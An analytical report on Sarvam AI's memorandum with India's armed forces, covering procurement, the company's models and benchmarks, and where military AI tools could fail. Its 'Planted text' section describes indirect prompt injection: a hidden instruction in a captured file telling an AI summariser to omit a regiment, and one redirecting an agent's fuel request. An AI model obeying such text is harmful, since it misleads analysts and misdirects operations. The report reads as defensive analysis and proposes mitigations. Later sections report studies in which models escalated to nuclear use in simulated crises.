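The revenue budget would probably be quicker. HQ IDS could pay for the search tool as a service, year by year, and an officer with enough delegated authority could approve it. But the new limits may not help much because, according to Business Standard, the sections on home-grown technology refer to "technology insertion for legacy/imported items" and new Indian sources. That wording suits a replacement part for an imported radar better than a new AI tool. The ordinary provisions for services might cover the tool instead. The revenue budget still seems the more likely route for a small first project, but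 a tool that links sensors across three services would almost certainly need the longer route.

Under the 2020 procedure, Sarvam would have to support a software system for its entire life after acceptance, including fixes and changes that users ask for. Updates and patches are free during the warranty period, and the original price has to include upgrades that users can foresee. A tool that HQ IDS accepted in 2030 would need support long after the memorandum had lapsed, so the project contract would have to cover that support.

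### Grants for young companies

Sarvam could also use public money to develop a system before anyone agrees to buy it. The Technology Development Fund, which DRDO runs for the ministry, gives grants of up to Rs 50 crore, or about $5.5 million. Most are far smaller. In June 2026, according to the Press Information Bureau, the fund had 80 projects under way with a total cost of Rs 334 crore, an average of just over Rs 4 crore each.

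iDEX, the ministry's innovation scheme, sets problems from the armed forces and pays startups, small firms and individual inventors to solve them. Its standard grants began with a ceiling of Rs 1.5 crore. A larger category, iDEX Prime, goes up to Rs 10 crore, and ADITI, a related scheme for critical technologies, goes up to Rs 25 crore. By March 2026 iDEX had led to 551 development contracts. The approved budgets, Rs 498.78 crore for iDEX and Rs 750 crore for ADITI, covered spending only until the end of that financial year, so a new Sarvam project would depend on their renewal.

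None of these sums is large for a company that raised $234 million in June. Getting one of the armed services to write down a need and test a prototype against it might be more useful to Sarvam than the money itself. The schemes may matter more to its smaller competitors.

### Who would own the result?

The 2020 procedure leaves many decisions about intellectual property to the individual project. It allows contracts that don't require the seller to hand over the source code. In that case, the military's auditors have to inspect the code using the company's facilities.

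The 2026 draft would change this. India would keep a product's source code, critical design data and the authority to upgrade it, according to *Special Report*, an article by Nishanth P for the defence publisher Janes. The law firm JSA (2026) describes the aim as "design ownership and perpetual access to critical intellectual property". If the ministry owned the search tool, it could hire another company to rewrite it. If it had only permanent access, it could inspect and repair the tool, but Sarvam might keep the right to decide who else could use it.

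Neither account mentions a model's parameters, which matter at least as much as the source code for AI. Anyone can download Sarvam 105B, so its original parameters are public. But if Sarvam trained the model further on naval reports, whoever held the new parameters might be able to recover parts of those reports, because models can sometimes reproduce passages from their training data. A search tool can avoid much of this risk by keeping the documents in a separate store and leaving the model unchanged. It is harder to build software that recognises ships or military slang this way.

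The rules on resale are also incomplete. A company needs the buyer's approval to sell another country a custom system it developed exclusively under the contract, so Sarvam could not export the search tool without that approval. The rules are less clear on whether Sarvam could use what it learned from officers' questions to improve a product for Indian banks.

Liability is also difficult because language models are expected to make some mistakes. Suppose the tool returns an old minefield map and a patrol relies on it. A warranty covers defects, so the contract would have to define how many mistakes amount to a defect. The parties could agree on 1,000 test questions and a maximum error rate, and make payment depend on the score. The procedure already requires criteria for judging success at each stage, and such a test could be one of them.

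The parties have not announced a price or a method of charging. With a free base model, HQ IDS would mainly be paying for adaptation, the surrounding software and engineers with security clearance. The parties also have not said what would happen if the services wanted to leave the agreement, or if Sarvam failed or changed owners. At a minimum, HQ IDS would need copies of the adapted models and the document index in a form another company could use.

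### One supplier or several?

The public accounts don't describe the agreement as exclusive, and the services already have AI from other Indian companies. Sarvam could still become hard to replace. Its engineers would learn the services' file formats and habits, and building each new project on the last would be cheapest. After three or four projects, a competitor with a better model might have to redo all of that work to win a bid. A flaw in a model shared by the Army, Navy and Air Force could also affect all three at once.

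However, Gowri, a researcher at an Indian air power think tank, argues that common infrastructure would reduce the duplication among the services' existing systems and make it easier to share data securely.

Gowri's argument is strong, but it is a better case for common infrastructure than for a single company. Most of the benefit she describes would come from shared data formats, shared access rules and a place to run software, all of which models from several companies could use. The 2020 procedure also supports this approach, since it calls for modular software and documented open interfaces, the connections through which one program uses another. If HQ IDS enforced those terms in the first contract, which would be much easier than adding them to the fifth, it could replace Sarvam's model later at a tolerable cost.

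The military's leaders seem to want closer relationships with suppliers. In October 2026 the Chief of Defence Staff, General N S Raja Subramani, told manufacturers to "create the demand first" with products that the forces would feel compelled to buy, according to Business Standard's *Build first, sell later* (2026). His example was Anduril, an American defence company that develops products with its own money and then sells them to the military. Subramani also wanted the forces and industry to see each other as partners, and said the forces should give industry a clear signal of demand for the next five to seven years.

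Sarvam fits this approach fairly well, because it had general-purpose models before it had a military customer for them. Officers who can try a working tool will probably write better requirements than officers who have to imagine one. But a five-year memorandum gives Sarvam a much clearer signal than it gives rival companies. HQ IDS could reduce Sarvam's advantage by publishing, at least in outline, the needs they identify together and letting other companies demonstrate their tools on the same test documents.

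## What can Sarvam's models do?

Sarvam's language models seem to handle Indian languages well for their size, and the larger one can now run on a single workstation card. They are far behind the best models of late 2026, especially at programming. The company also has smaller models for speech and scanned documents. It doesn't appear to have released one for satellite images, radar or drone video, although the memorandum is supposed to give the armed forces geospatial and perception systems.

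### Sarvam 30B and Sarvam 105B

Sarvam presented both models at the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, and anyone could download them by early March. The entry in the government's model library, Sarvam AI's *sarvam-105b* (2026), is dated 6 March. The Apache 2.0 licence lets others run and modify the models and sell the result without paying Sarvam, so the Army could have started using them without a memorandum.

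A language model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its context window is the most text it can take into account at once. The figures below come from Sarvam AI's technical post, *Open-Sourcing Sarvam 30B and 105B*; a review by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, *Sarvam 105B and Sarvam 30B* (2026); and two pages by the cloud company Vultr, *Sarvam 105b* and *Sarvam 30b*.

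| | Sarvam 30B | Sarvam 105B |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 32 billion | 106 billion |
| Parameters active for each token | about 2.4 billion | about 10.3 billion |
| Experts chosen for each token | 6 of 128, plus a shared one | 8 of 128, plus a shared one |
| Training data | 16 trillion tokens | 12 trillion tokens |
| Context window | 32,000 to 128,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens |

The smaller model's context window is given as a range because sources disagree. At the launch, Business Today's *Sarvam AI launches 30B and 105B open source models* (2026) gave 32,000 tokens, while Artificial Analysis gives 65,000 and Vultr 128,000.

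The "experts" in the table are part of a design called a mixture of experts. In an ordinary language model every parameter takes part in processing every token. A mixture of experts divides much of the model into separate blocks and uses only a few of them at a time. Sarvam 105B has 32 layers, and a layer that contains experts handles a token like this:

1. An attention step compares the token with the text before it, so that the model treats "bank" differently after "river" than after "savings".
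2. A small component called the router scores each of the 128 experts for this token.
3. The router sends the token to the eight experts with the highest scores. A shared expert processes every token regardless of the scores.
4. The layer combines the experts' outputs, giving more weight to those with higher scores, and passes the result to the next layer.

After the last layer, the model produces the next token and the process starts again. The word "expert" is a little misleading, because each block's specialism emerges during training and seldom matches a subject that a person would recognise, such as artillery or Tamil. A router can send nearly everything to a few experts, which wastes the others. To prevent this, Sarvam scores each expert separately, instead of making them compete for a fixed total, and adds a correction that evens out the load.

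Sarvam 105B uses only about a tenth of its parameters for any one token, which reduces computation. The design doesn't reduce memory use, because the machine has to hold all the parameters when the next token may require different experts.

Sarvam trained both models in India in three stages. In the first, the models learned to predict text, including web pages, code, mathematics, specialised material and writing in several languages, with a substantial share in the ten most-spoken Indian languages. The company generated some of this text artificially. In the second stage, the models learned from example questions and answers, including records of agents using software tools. The third was reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and training strengthens the behaviour that earned high scores. Some scores came from automatic checks, such as whether a program ran correctly,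 and others from written criteria.

The second stage also included examples of safe answers to dangerous requests, some of them specific to India. This could hinder military work, because a model that has learned to refuse questions about explosives might also refuse to tell an engineer officer how to clear a minefield. Sarvam would presumably have to retrain the models for such users, but it doesn't seem to have discussed this publicly.

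### The November 2026 version

Less than four weeks after it announced the memorandum, Sarvam replaced the larger model's parameters but kept its design. It released the new version, Sarvam-105B-1711, on 22 November 2026, and its online service now uses that version under the old name, according to Sarvam AI's *Sarvam-105B*. The company reports better reasoning, tool use and Indian-language ability, Kanchwala writes in *India's Sarvam AI Launches Upgraded 105B Model*.

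For the armed forces, the most useful change may be a compressed version that takes up 65 gigabytes and fits on one Nvidia card with 96 gigabytes of memory. It stores most of the model's 105 billion parameters in four bits, or half a byte, each. At that rate, all of them would take up about 53 gigabytes, and the other 12 or so are probably needed because Sarvam stored some parts more precisely. Such a card fits in a desktop workstation, so a ship or a brigade headquarters could plausibly run the model without a data centre. A single card would serve only a limited number of people at once, and compression usually reduces accuracy somewhat.

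The company also cut its price by about two thirds, to roughly $0.15 per million tokens, though that matters little to a customer that runs the model on its own machines. The length of the new context window is uncertain. Sarvam's documentation gives 128,000 tokens, but the Taiwanese news report *印度 Sarvam AI 發表升級版開源模型 單張顯卡即可運行* (葉, 2026) gives 160,000.

Sarvam has other language models. In July it announced a platform on which organisations can adapt models with 7 billion and 70 billion parameters, both trained on 2 trillion tokens, according to ANI's *Sarvam AI Launches Epoch Builder for India-Centric AI Models* (2026). Government bodies are among the intended customers. In early November it launched Prism, a model built on Sarvam 105B that responds in 44 milliseconds, according to Free Press Journal's *Sarvam AI Unveils Prism Decision-Making Model With 44ms Response Time*. Sarvam calls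 Prism a "decision-making" model, which probably means it chooses quickly between set options, such as which department should take a call, rather than making the kind of decision a commander makes.

Sarvam was still planning a much larger model, with more than a trillion parameters, when Kanchwala wrote *Sarvam Bets Big On India's AI Future With Trillion-Parameter Model*. If Sarvam finishes it during the five-year memorandum, the armed forces could end up using a model quite different from the one Sarvam named in October.

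### Indian languages

Indian soldiers speak and write many languages, often two in the same sentence. An AI system that works well only in formal English would miss much of what they report. Sarvam plausibly has an advantage here, partly because of how its models divide text into tokens.

A program called a tokeniser divides text into tokens before the model processes it. Most tokenisers are trained on mostly English text, so they keep common English words whole and break words in other scripts into small fragments. The usual measure of this splitting is fertility, the average number of tokens per word. As an illustration, suppose a soldier sends a six-word Hindi message saying that a vehicle has stopped near the bridge. A tokeniser with a fertility of 1.5 would turn it into about 9 tokens, and one with a fertility of 5 would turn it into about 30. At the higher rate, the model needs more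 than three times as many steps to write the same message, and its context window fills up more than three times as fast. A window of 128,000 tokens holds about 85,000 words of reports at 1.5 tokens per word, but fewer than 26,000 at 5.

Sarvam AI designed its tokeniser for all 22 languages on India's official list, which use 12 scripts. Sarvam says the tokeniser reduces the number of tokens most in languages with little text online, such as Odia, Santali and Manipuri. In the company's own tests on a high-end Nvidia processor, Sarvam 30B produced three to six times as much text as a comparable version of Qwen3, a Chinese open-weight model, at the same response time. The advantage grew to as much as ten times in Indian languages when Sarvam included the effect of its tokeniser. Such efficiency would help a headquarters with a few machines and no outside cloud.

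Messages also mix languages and scripts. A soldier might type "gaadi bridge ke paas ruki hai", which is Hindi in Latin letters with an English word. A program that expects Hindi in its own script may fail to recognise this as Hindi. Sarvam trained its models on native script, Latin script and mixed text, and tested them in both scripts.

Sarvam's documentation for its larger model lists only English and the ten most-spoken Indian languages, although Business Today's *Sarvam AI unveils ‘Chanakya’ vertical for critical, high-security AI needs* (2026) credits the models with support for 22 Indian languages. Kashmiri, Dogri and Manipuri are on India's official list of 22 but have too few speakers to be among the ten. All three are spoken in border regions where the Army has many troops. The documentation also doesn't list Mandarin, which the forces would need for intercepted Chinese messages.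 A model trained on general web data will have learned some Mandarin, but Sarvam doesn't appear to have published results for it.

Sarvam's speech-recognition model, Saaras, does cover all 22. According to the Press Information Bureau, it accepts telephone audio sampled 8,000 times a second. Audio sampled at that rate loses every sound above 4,000 hertz, including much of what separates an "s" from an "f". Military voice radio often has a similar limit, but a radio message may also have engine noise, call signs and a speaker who is out of breath. There seem to be no public results for Saaras under such conditions. Sarvam AI's *Announcing Sarvam Edge* describes smaller models for speech recognition, speech synthesis and translation that run on the device. A patrol with no connection might be able to use them on a phone to talk to villagers.

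Old paper files are another obstacle for a military that wants to search its records. Sarvam AI's *Sarvam Vision* describes a 3-billion-parameter model that reads text in images, charts and complicated tables, and writes captions for pictures. The company reports a score of 84.3 percent on a public test of turning scanned pages into text, according to South First's *Sarvam AI unveils LLMs trained for Indian languages* (2026). The score is for the English part of the test, so it is weak evidence of how well the model would read a stamped, handwritten Hindi logbook.

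Sarvam Vision is also the closest of the company's public models to a perception system. Finding a camouflaged gun in a satellite image is much harder than captioning a photograph, because the gun may cover only a few pixels and must be located to within metres. Sarvam may have unpublished models for this, or it may plan to build or buy them.

Sarvam AI's main evidence of its models' language skills is a test it designed itself. It started with 110 questions in English: 50 of general conversation and 20 each on science and technology, mathematics and programming. It had them translated into 22 languages, each in two scripts, for 4,840 versions. Google's Gemini 3 then compared pairs of answers, one from Sarvam's model and one from a rival, on fluency, use of the right language and script, usefulness and length. Sarvam 105B won 90 percent of the comparisons on average, and 84 percent on the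 technical subjects.

This is good evidence that the model writes more natural Indian-language text than its rivals, but a win rate doesn't measure how good the winning answers were. A model can win nine comparisons out of ten with mediocre answers if its rivals' answers are worse. Sarvam's own later results suggest that this may have happened. The February version, which won 90 percent of its comparisons, scored 30.1 on the measure of Indian-language ability that Sarvam used in November, while the new version scored 79.1, as 葉 reports.

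### The company's benchmarks and independent tests

Sarvam AI compared the February version of its larger model with three open-weight models of about the same size on 14 tests of general ability. Sarvam's model beat GLM-4.5-Air, from the Chinese company Z.ai, on 13 of them, but did worse than OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on eight.

The company also compared it with larger models from 2025. The model had the highest score, 68.3, on Tau2, which tests how well a model uses software tools to solve simulated customers' problems. But on SWE-bench Verified, which tests repairing faults in real software, it scored 45.0, against 66.6 for Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet and 68.1 for OpenAI's o4-mini. The company argued that models of a similar scale were a fairer comparison, because newer models came from much bigger computing clusters and budgets. That is reasonable for judging Sarvam's engineers, but it won't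 matter much to an officer choosing a tool.

The post also appears to contain at least one error. The table lists the smaller model's score on a mathematics competition as 80.0, but the text lists it as 88.3, which is the larger model's score.

Artificial Analysis tested both models in April 2026 and was less impressed. On its index of general ability, Sarvam 105B scored 18, compared with 23 for GLM-4.5-Air and 33 for gpt-oss-120b. Sarvam 30B scored 12, compared with 30 for GLM-4.7-Flash, which is in the same size class. The larger model's rivals all use more parameters per token, so they need more computing for each answer.

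Sarvam 105B beat GLM-4.5-Air on almost every test in Sarvam's comparison but finished behind it in Artificial Analysis's, probably mainly because the two used different tests. Mathematics and exam questions make up much of Sarvam's list, while Artificial Analysis also tests difficult work on a computer's command line and factual recall, both of which Sarvam's models do badly. Sarvam 105B succeeded on 1.5 percent of the command-line tasks and GLM-4.5-Air on 20.5 percent. The factual recall test adds points for correct answers and subtracts them for wrong ones, so declining to answer scores better than a wrong answer. Sarvam 105B scored minus 60, which is what a model would get if it answered 15 questions out of 100 correctly, got 75 wrong and declined 10. According to Artificial Analysis, both Sarvam models tried to answer far more questions than comparable models did.

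The firm also found Sarvam 105B relatively strong on agent tasks. It scored 25 on the firm's combined measure, ahead of GLM-4.5-Air at 21, and slightly outscored that model on a set of tasks modelled on professional office work. These findings fit Sarvam's own Tau2 result and are encouraging for staff work such as filling in forms and drafting documents.

All of the April results are for the old parameters. Sarvam reports that the new version averages 73.9 on eight tests of conversational agents, up from 42.6. Kanchwala reports that a user of X put Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite at 74.0 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna at 66.3 on the same scale. Sarvam says in its notes on the model that its results come from internal testing. There don't seem to be any independent results yet, and the benchmark figures on Sarvam's documentation page are still those it published for the February version.

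Even if independent testers confirm the new scores, Sarvam's new version would only match the small, cheap models of late 2026. The company places it in the "Flash-Lite" class. Google and OpenAI also sell much stronger models, which a foreign military with access to American AI would probably want for its hardest problems.

### Which military tasks need a stronger model?

Many of the tasks in the announcement don't need a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable available. A good small model can translate a villager's complaint, summarise patrol reports, transcribe a briefing or find the right page of a maintenance manual. For these jobs, speed, language coverage and the ability to run on a closed network may matter more than a score in advanced mathematics. The larger model's poor factual recall also matters less in document search, where it works from retrieved passages, than it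 would if an officer asked about a foreign missile's range without providing a document.

Sarvam's model is weaker at programming and seldom completes hard command-line tasks. The AI fabric would need a great deal of software to connect old databases, and the model won't write much of it unaided. Sarvam's engineers can write the code themselves or use a stronger model outside the secure network, but soldiers who want the model to build tools for them inside the network would be seriously limited. Cyber defence also involves a lot of command-line work. The independent results suggest that the February version was a poor fit for it, though Sarvam has cybersecurity in mind for its next model.

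Long agent runs are the hardest case because errors compound, so a small gap in reliability between two models can decide whether an agent is useful. Suppose an agent must complete 20 steps to plan a convoy, and a mistake at any step spoils the plan. If it gets each step right 99 percent of the time, it will finish correctly in about 82 percent of attempts. At 95 percent per step, it will do so in only about 36 percent. Sarvam's models look better suited to short tasks where a person checks each result, which avoids much of this problem.

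Target acquisition and data fusion depend mainly on models that interpret images and signals, and on software that determines whether two sensors have detected the same vehicle, so a stronger language model would not solve them either. It could still help with smaller tasks, such as extracting a place and time from a patrol's written report.

### Sarvam-M and the Token Factory dispute

Sarvam's best-known model in 2025, Sarvam-M, was an adaptation of a foreign one, which is the most obvious criticism of the company's earlier work. Sarvam released it in May 2025, a month after the government chose the company to build a sovereign model, according to Sarvam AI's *Latest news*. NVIDIA (2025) lists its architecture as Mistral Small, a model from the French company Mistral. Sarvam-M also wasn't especially strong, scoring 8 on the Artificial Analysis index.

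Sarvam responded by training its next two models, Sarvam 30B and Sarvam 105B, itself. When they launched, Business Today quoted the claim that "everything that Sarvam has built is from scratch." That is true of these two models but not of Sarvam-M, which the company has since withdrawn from its online service.

A similar argument broke out in November 2026 over Token Factory, a service on which Sarvam runs other developers' models for paying customers. Six of its eight models are Chinese, according to *Sarvam Unveils Upgraded 105B AI Model* (Faisal, 2026). Critics said a company the government had chosen to build an Indian model should be doing research, not hosting foreign models. Pratyush Kumar, Sarvam's co-founder, replied that running models for customers did not conflict with training Sarvam's own. He also argued that many Indian businesses need fast service and need their data to stay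 in the country.

Kumar's reply is fair, since a company can do both, but the service suggests that some Indian customers want models other than Sarvam's. Sarvam AI tells buyers of its agent software that they can "bring your own model or use ours", so under the memorandum it could supply the armed forces with that software running on another developer's model. The announcement promises an AI layer "built in India", which would be hard to reconcile with a Chinese model, but the public terms don't require every model to be Sarvam's own.

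### Chanakya

Chanakya is a division that installs and adapts Sarvam's technology, not a separate model. When Sarvam launched it in March 2026, the company promised "on-prem deployments in air-gapped environments" in a post on X, Firstpost reported. On-premise software runs on the customer's own machines at its own site. If that site is air-gapped, engineers couldn't log in from Bengaluru to fix a fault, so they would have to carry the model in on a physical disk, test it there, and bring in every later correction the same way.

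The basic claim is plausible, since anyone can download Sarvam 105B and the compressed version needs only one card. But some of the abilities the company advertises would be lost on an air-gapped system. For example, the company highlights the February version's score of 49.5 on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web. An air-gapped system has no web access, so the agent could search only the documents the customer had loaded.

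The launch post also promised "multi-modal data ingestion", or taking in more than one kind of data, such as text and images. Sarvam 105B accepts only text, so a Chanakya system would need another model, perhaps Sarvam Vision, to turn images into words first. Sarvam 105B would not receive any details that the image model missed.

The last promise was "production-grade agentic workflows", meaning agents reliable enough for daily use. Their reliability depends as much on the surrounding software as on the model. On its page about commercial agents, Sarvam says it records every action, limits what each user can see, and lets customers change suppliers without rewriting everything. If Chanakya offers the same features, the records would help with an inquiry after a mistake, and the option to switch would ease some of the worry about depending on a single supplier.

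Sarvam has described Chanakya's systems as "dual use", for both companies and strategic customers such as the armed forces. This makes it less clear what Sarvam meant in October when it called the division "firewalled". If a bank and the Navy use versions of the same software, the separation presumably doesn't extend to the technology. A strict separation of data would also limit how much Sarvam could use its military work to improve its civilian products.

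There is little public evidence of Chanakya at work. Sarvam named no customers at the launch. It had disclosed no signed defence contract under the division by 22 April 2026, according to NiftyTrader (2026), a stock market website, and no military installation appears to have become public since.

The best-documented government use of Sarvam's technology is civilian. The authority that runs Aadhaar, India's national digital identity programme, uses the company's AI for spoken feedback and fraud alerts, according to NVIDIA, which supplies Sarvam's processors and has an interest in its success. Aadhaar covers more than a billion people, so this is some evidence that Sarvam can run large-scale speech systems for a demanding public body. But a fraud alert is much simpler than a decision-support system, and the authority's callers use ordinary telephone lines.

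## What would the planned applications do, and where could they fail?

Neither Sarvam nor HQ IDS appears to have published a design for any application under the memorandum. But the general methods behind such systems are public, so we can describe what each would probably do and where it tends to fail. Sarvam's versions could differ in many details.

### Searching files and drafting answers

A knowledge-management tool would probably use retrieval-augmented generation, as the Army's Jigyasa does. The method has five steps:

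1. Software turns every file into plain text and cuts it into passages of perhaps a few hundred words.
2. A small model converts each passage into a long list of numbers, in such a way that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. "Short of fuel" and "diesel nearly gone" end up close together although they share no words.
3. When an officer asks a question, the software converts the question in the same way and finds the nearest passages, leaving out files the officer has no clearance to read.
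4. A language model receives the question and the best few passages, with an instruction to answer only from them and to cite them.
5. The model writes the answer.

The last step can also be used on its own. Organiser lists several tools in EKAM, the Army's existing toolset, that work on text the user supplies: Saar condenses long operational reports, Lipik drafts letters, and Manthan answers questions about a single complicated file.

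Many failures start with the search. If the store holds surveys of the same bridge from 2019 and 2025, the software will treat the two passages as almost identical and may return the older one. The model would then accurately summarise the wrong document. Even if the search finds the right survey, the model may add something that isn't in it. For example, if the survey gives the bridge's length but no load limit, the model may make up a limit, because it writes whatever is likely to come next and a question about load limits is likely to be followed by a number.

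These errors compound. For example, if the search finds the right passage for 90 questions in 100, and the model reports a correct passage accurately 95 percent of the time, about 86 answers will be right. The other 14 or so may read just as smoothly. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026), an essay on wargames by two analysts at an American nuclear weapons laboratory, lists invented facts among the known faults of language models and adds that they get worse over long stretches of text while the tone stays confident.

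The Army doesn't appear to have published an error rate for Jigyasa. Independent testers found that the February version of Sarvam 105B seldom declined to answer, so a fair trial of a tool built on it would include many questions that the files can't answer and measure how often the tool declines them. Citations also help, but only if officers open the survey and check.

### Planted text

An adversary can also attack such a tool by placing instructions in the documents it retrieves. A language model receives its own instructions and the retrieved passages as one run of text, and has no fully reliable way to tell them apart. Researchers call this indirect prompt injection.

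Suppose an intelligence cell loads the contents of a captured laptop. One file contains an instruction, in white letters on a white page, for any AI that summarises the file to leave out a particular regiment. No human reader would notice it, but the software extracts it with the rest of the text, and the model may follow it. A cruder attack plants a false report instead. If the enemy words the report to resemble the questions analysts are likely to ask, it will rank near the top of the search results.

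An air gap gives less protection here than it seems to. It stops outsiders from logging in, but text still arrives on disks, and much intelligence work involves bringing in text written by the other side.

A planted instruction can make a search tool give a misleading answer. It can do more harm in an AI agent, which can act on what it reads, and Sarvam's offering includes software for running agents. If an agent reads incoming messages and also fills in supply requests, one planted sentence could make it send fuel to the wrong depot. Developers can strip out hidden text and train filters to spot suspicious instructions, but instructions can be phrased in endless ways and filters will miss some. Limiting what an agent can do is more reliable. For example, an agent that reads captured files could be allowed to draft a request but not send it. Such limits also remove some of the time savings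 that make agents attractive.

### Matching tracks from different sensors

Data fusion mostly works on tracks. A track is a sensor's running estimate of one object's position, speed and direction, along with how far off that estimate might be. The hard part is deciding which Navy and Air Force tracks belong to the same boat.

The software first converts all the tracks to one clock and one map. It then projects each track forward to the same moment and compares the gaps between them with the sensors' usual errors. For example, a coastal radar with a typical error of 300 metres might put a boat 10.0 kilometres offshore, while a drone camera with a typical error of 100 metres puts a boat on the same bearing at 10.4 kilometres. The two errors combine to about 316 metres (the square root of 300² plus 100²), so a gap of 400 metres is unremarkable and the software would probably treat the two readings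 as one boat. It would then average the positions, giving the drone nine times the radar's weight because its error is a third as large. That puts the boat at 10.36 kilometres, with a typical error of about 95 metres, slightly smaller than the drone's alone.

This works well for one boat, but in a fishing fleet a single radar track may be close enough to match five camera tracks. The software has to find the set of pairings with the least total mismatch, using speed, heading and type to separate boats that are close together. It can mistakenly show one boat as two, merge two boats into one, or swap the identities of two boats when they cross. A swap is probably the most dangerous error for targeting, because the label "hostile" can move from a smuggler's boat to a trawler without anything on the screen looking odd.

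Late data causes similar trouble. A vehicle travelling at 60 kilometres an hour covers 500 metres in 30 seconds, so a report whose timestamp is 30 seconds off may be matched to the wrong vehicle or to none. This matters in the mountains, where CENJOWS (2026), a think tank for India's armed forces, describes old hardware, delays in reaching the cloud and "connectivity shadows" along the border.

A subtler mistake is to count one observation twice. If headquarters radios the drone's sighting of a vehicle to a patrol, and the patrol then reports the vehicle because of that message, the two reports look independent even though both come from the drone. Good fusion software records where each report came from, which it can do only if all three services attach that information in the same format.

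India's larger difficulty may be getting its existing equipment to work as one system. Indian Navy captain Vikramaditya argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Transformation of Modern Warfare* that the country mainly lacks the networks, data standards and institutions to do this. He recommends starting with AI tools for narrow, well-defined operational jobs while the forces build those foundations.

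### From detection to a target list

Target acquisition adds a run of judgements about a single object. Systems of this kind generally go through four stages:

- **Detection.** A model scans an image and marks anything that might be of interest, with a score for each mark. Users set a threshold, and the software shows only marks that score above it. A lower threshold catches more targets and more tractors.
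- **Identification.** Another model, or the same one, estimates what the object is. Telling a truck from a missile launcher is one problem, and telling whose truck it is can be much harder. Radio emissions may help, as they did in the Army's system in Operation Sindoor.
- **Location.** The software converts a position in the image into a position on the ground, using the camera's own position, its angle and a map of the terrain. Small errors grow with distance. A camera three kilometres away that is half a degree off will misplace the object by about 26 metres, or about twice that along flat ground if the camera is looking down at 30 degrees.
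- **Nomination.** The software puts the object on a list of candidates, with its evidence and often a priority, for a person to approve or reject.

A mistake at any stage carries through to the target list. A school bus misidentified as a military vehicle could be listed even if its coordinates are accurate, and a correctly identified gun with the wrong coordinates may lead to a strike on the house next to it.

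The most common failure in this kind of search is false alarms, because harmless objects far outnumber targets. In an invented example, drones photograph 10,000 objects near a border, of which 20 are targets and 9,980 are cars, farm machinery, sheds and rocks. A detector that finds 95 percent of the targets and wrongly flags 2 percent of everything else will mark 19 targets and about 200 harmless objects, so fewer than 9 percent of its alarms are correct.

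The detector classifies 98 percent of the 10,000 objects correctly, and a supplier could truthfully advertise it as 98 percent accurate. Most of its alarms are still false because real targets are so rare. If 2,000 of the 10,000 objects had been targets, the same detector would have raised 1,900 correct alarms and 160 false ones, so 92 percent of its alarms would have been right. A test on images with many tanks can therefore make a system look far more reliable than it will be for an officer watching an ordinary valley.

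A second sensor helps a great deal if its errors are independent of the first one's. Suppose a radar with the same error rates examines the same objects, and the software raises an alarm only when both sensors detect a target. The radar confirms about 18 of the 19 targets. It also wrongly confirms 2 percent of the 200 false alarms, or about four. Most alarms are now correct, but the system misses one more target.

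But the two sensors' mistakes are usually related. An inflatable decoy with a metal coating looks like a gun to both a camera and a radar, and a long pipe on a trailer may too. The table shows what happens if the second sensor repeats some of the first one's false alarms but still confirms 95 percent of the real targets.

| Arrangement | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
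|---|---|---|---|
| One detector | 19 | 200 | 9% |
| Second sensor, independent errors | 18 | 4 | 82% |
| Second sensor repeats a tenth of the false alarms | 18 | 20 | 47% |
| Second sensor repeats half of the false alarms | 18 | 100 | 15% |

If the two sensors share half their errors, the second adds little. The memorandum could make this problem worse, because the three services would share their perception systems. If an Army drone and an Air Force aircraft send pictures to the same model, and that model mistakes a certain kind of irrigation pump for a mortar, two matching reports are very weak evidence of a mortar. HQ IDS could partly protect itself by having another supplier's model, trained on different data, check the most serious target nominations. It could also ask every supplier for the number of false alarms per real target in ordinary conditions.

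### Comparing courses of action

In a headquarters, decision support often means comparing courses of action. The staff take the commander's aim, draft two or three ways to achieve it, test each against the enemy's likely response, and score the results. The commander then picks one, changes it or tells the staff to start again. Software can speed up the staff's work. A route planner can estimate travel times, a simulation can run a plan a thousand times with different weather, and a language model can draft the options and write up the comparison.

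The scores depend on weights that somebody has to choose, even though they look objective. For example, a convoy might have two possible routes, a northern one that scores 9 out of 10 for speed and 5 for safety, and a southern one that scores 5 for speed and 8 for safety. If speed counts for 60 percent of the total and safety for 40, the northern route wins by 7.4 to 6.2. If those weights are swapped, the southern route wins by 6.8 to 6.6. When a tool sets the weights automatically or hides them in a menu, much of the decision is made before it reaches the commander.

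A language model's draft can also narrow the staff's choices by leaving out options. If the draft doesn't include waiting a day, the staff may not think of it. A missing option is much harder to notice than a wrong number, and most of the published evidence on how language models advise in a military crisis relates to this problem in some way.

### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

The best-known experiment, *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), had three models, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of two invented nuclear powers. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast the other side's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. The options ranged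 from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield, in 95 percent of the games. Both sides made nuclear signals, such as alerts, in the same percentage of games. Threats of strategic nuclear attack occurred in 76 percent. All-out nuclear war happened only three times. In two of those cases, the model had chosen a less drastic action, which the game's random accidents then escalated to the maximum. No model ever chose any of the eight options ranging from a minimal concession to surrender.

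One model, GPT-5.2, used nuclear weapons in 17 percent of open-ended games but in every game with a time limit. Testers who give a decision aid only questions without deadlines could miss such a change.

The figures come from 21 games, which Payne accepts are too few for firm statistics. The deadlines were part of particular scenarios, so he couldn't fully separate their effect from the rest of the story. Under the game's rules, whichever side escalated further in a turn generally gained territory, and enough territory won the game, so the models' escalation was to some extent good play.

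League and Dawson tried something similar and at first got a very different result. Their AI players, two nuclear-armed states with an old border dispute, found ways out of the crisis in the first version, and again in the second, after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. In the third, the researchers told that side to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and nuclear weapons were used. League and Dawson suspect that escalation depends more on the goals a game sets than on the models. But they ran each version only a few times, and their players could write any move they liked, while Payne's chose from a menu, so they can't tell which difference was responsible.

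Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, put more of the blame on the models' training data. Writing on nuclear strategy covers threats and resolve much more than how to accept defeat. Governments also publicly exaggerate how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, since deterrence depends on it, and their private doubts seldom appear in the training data.

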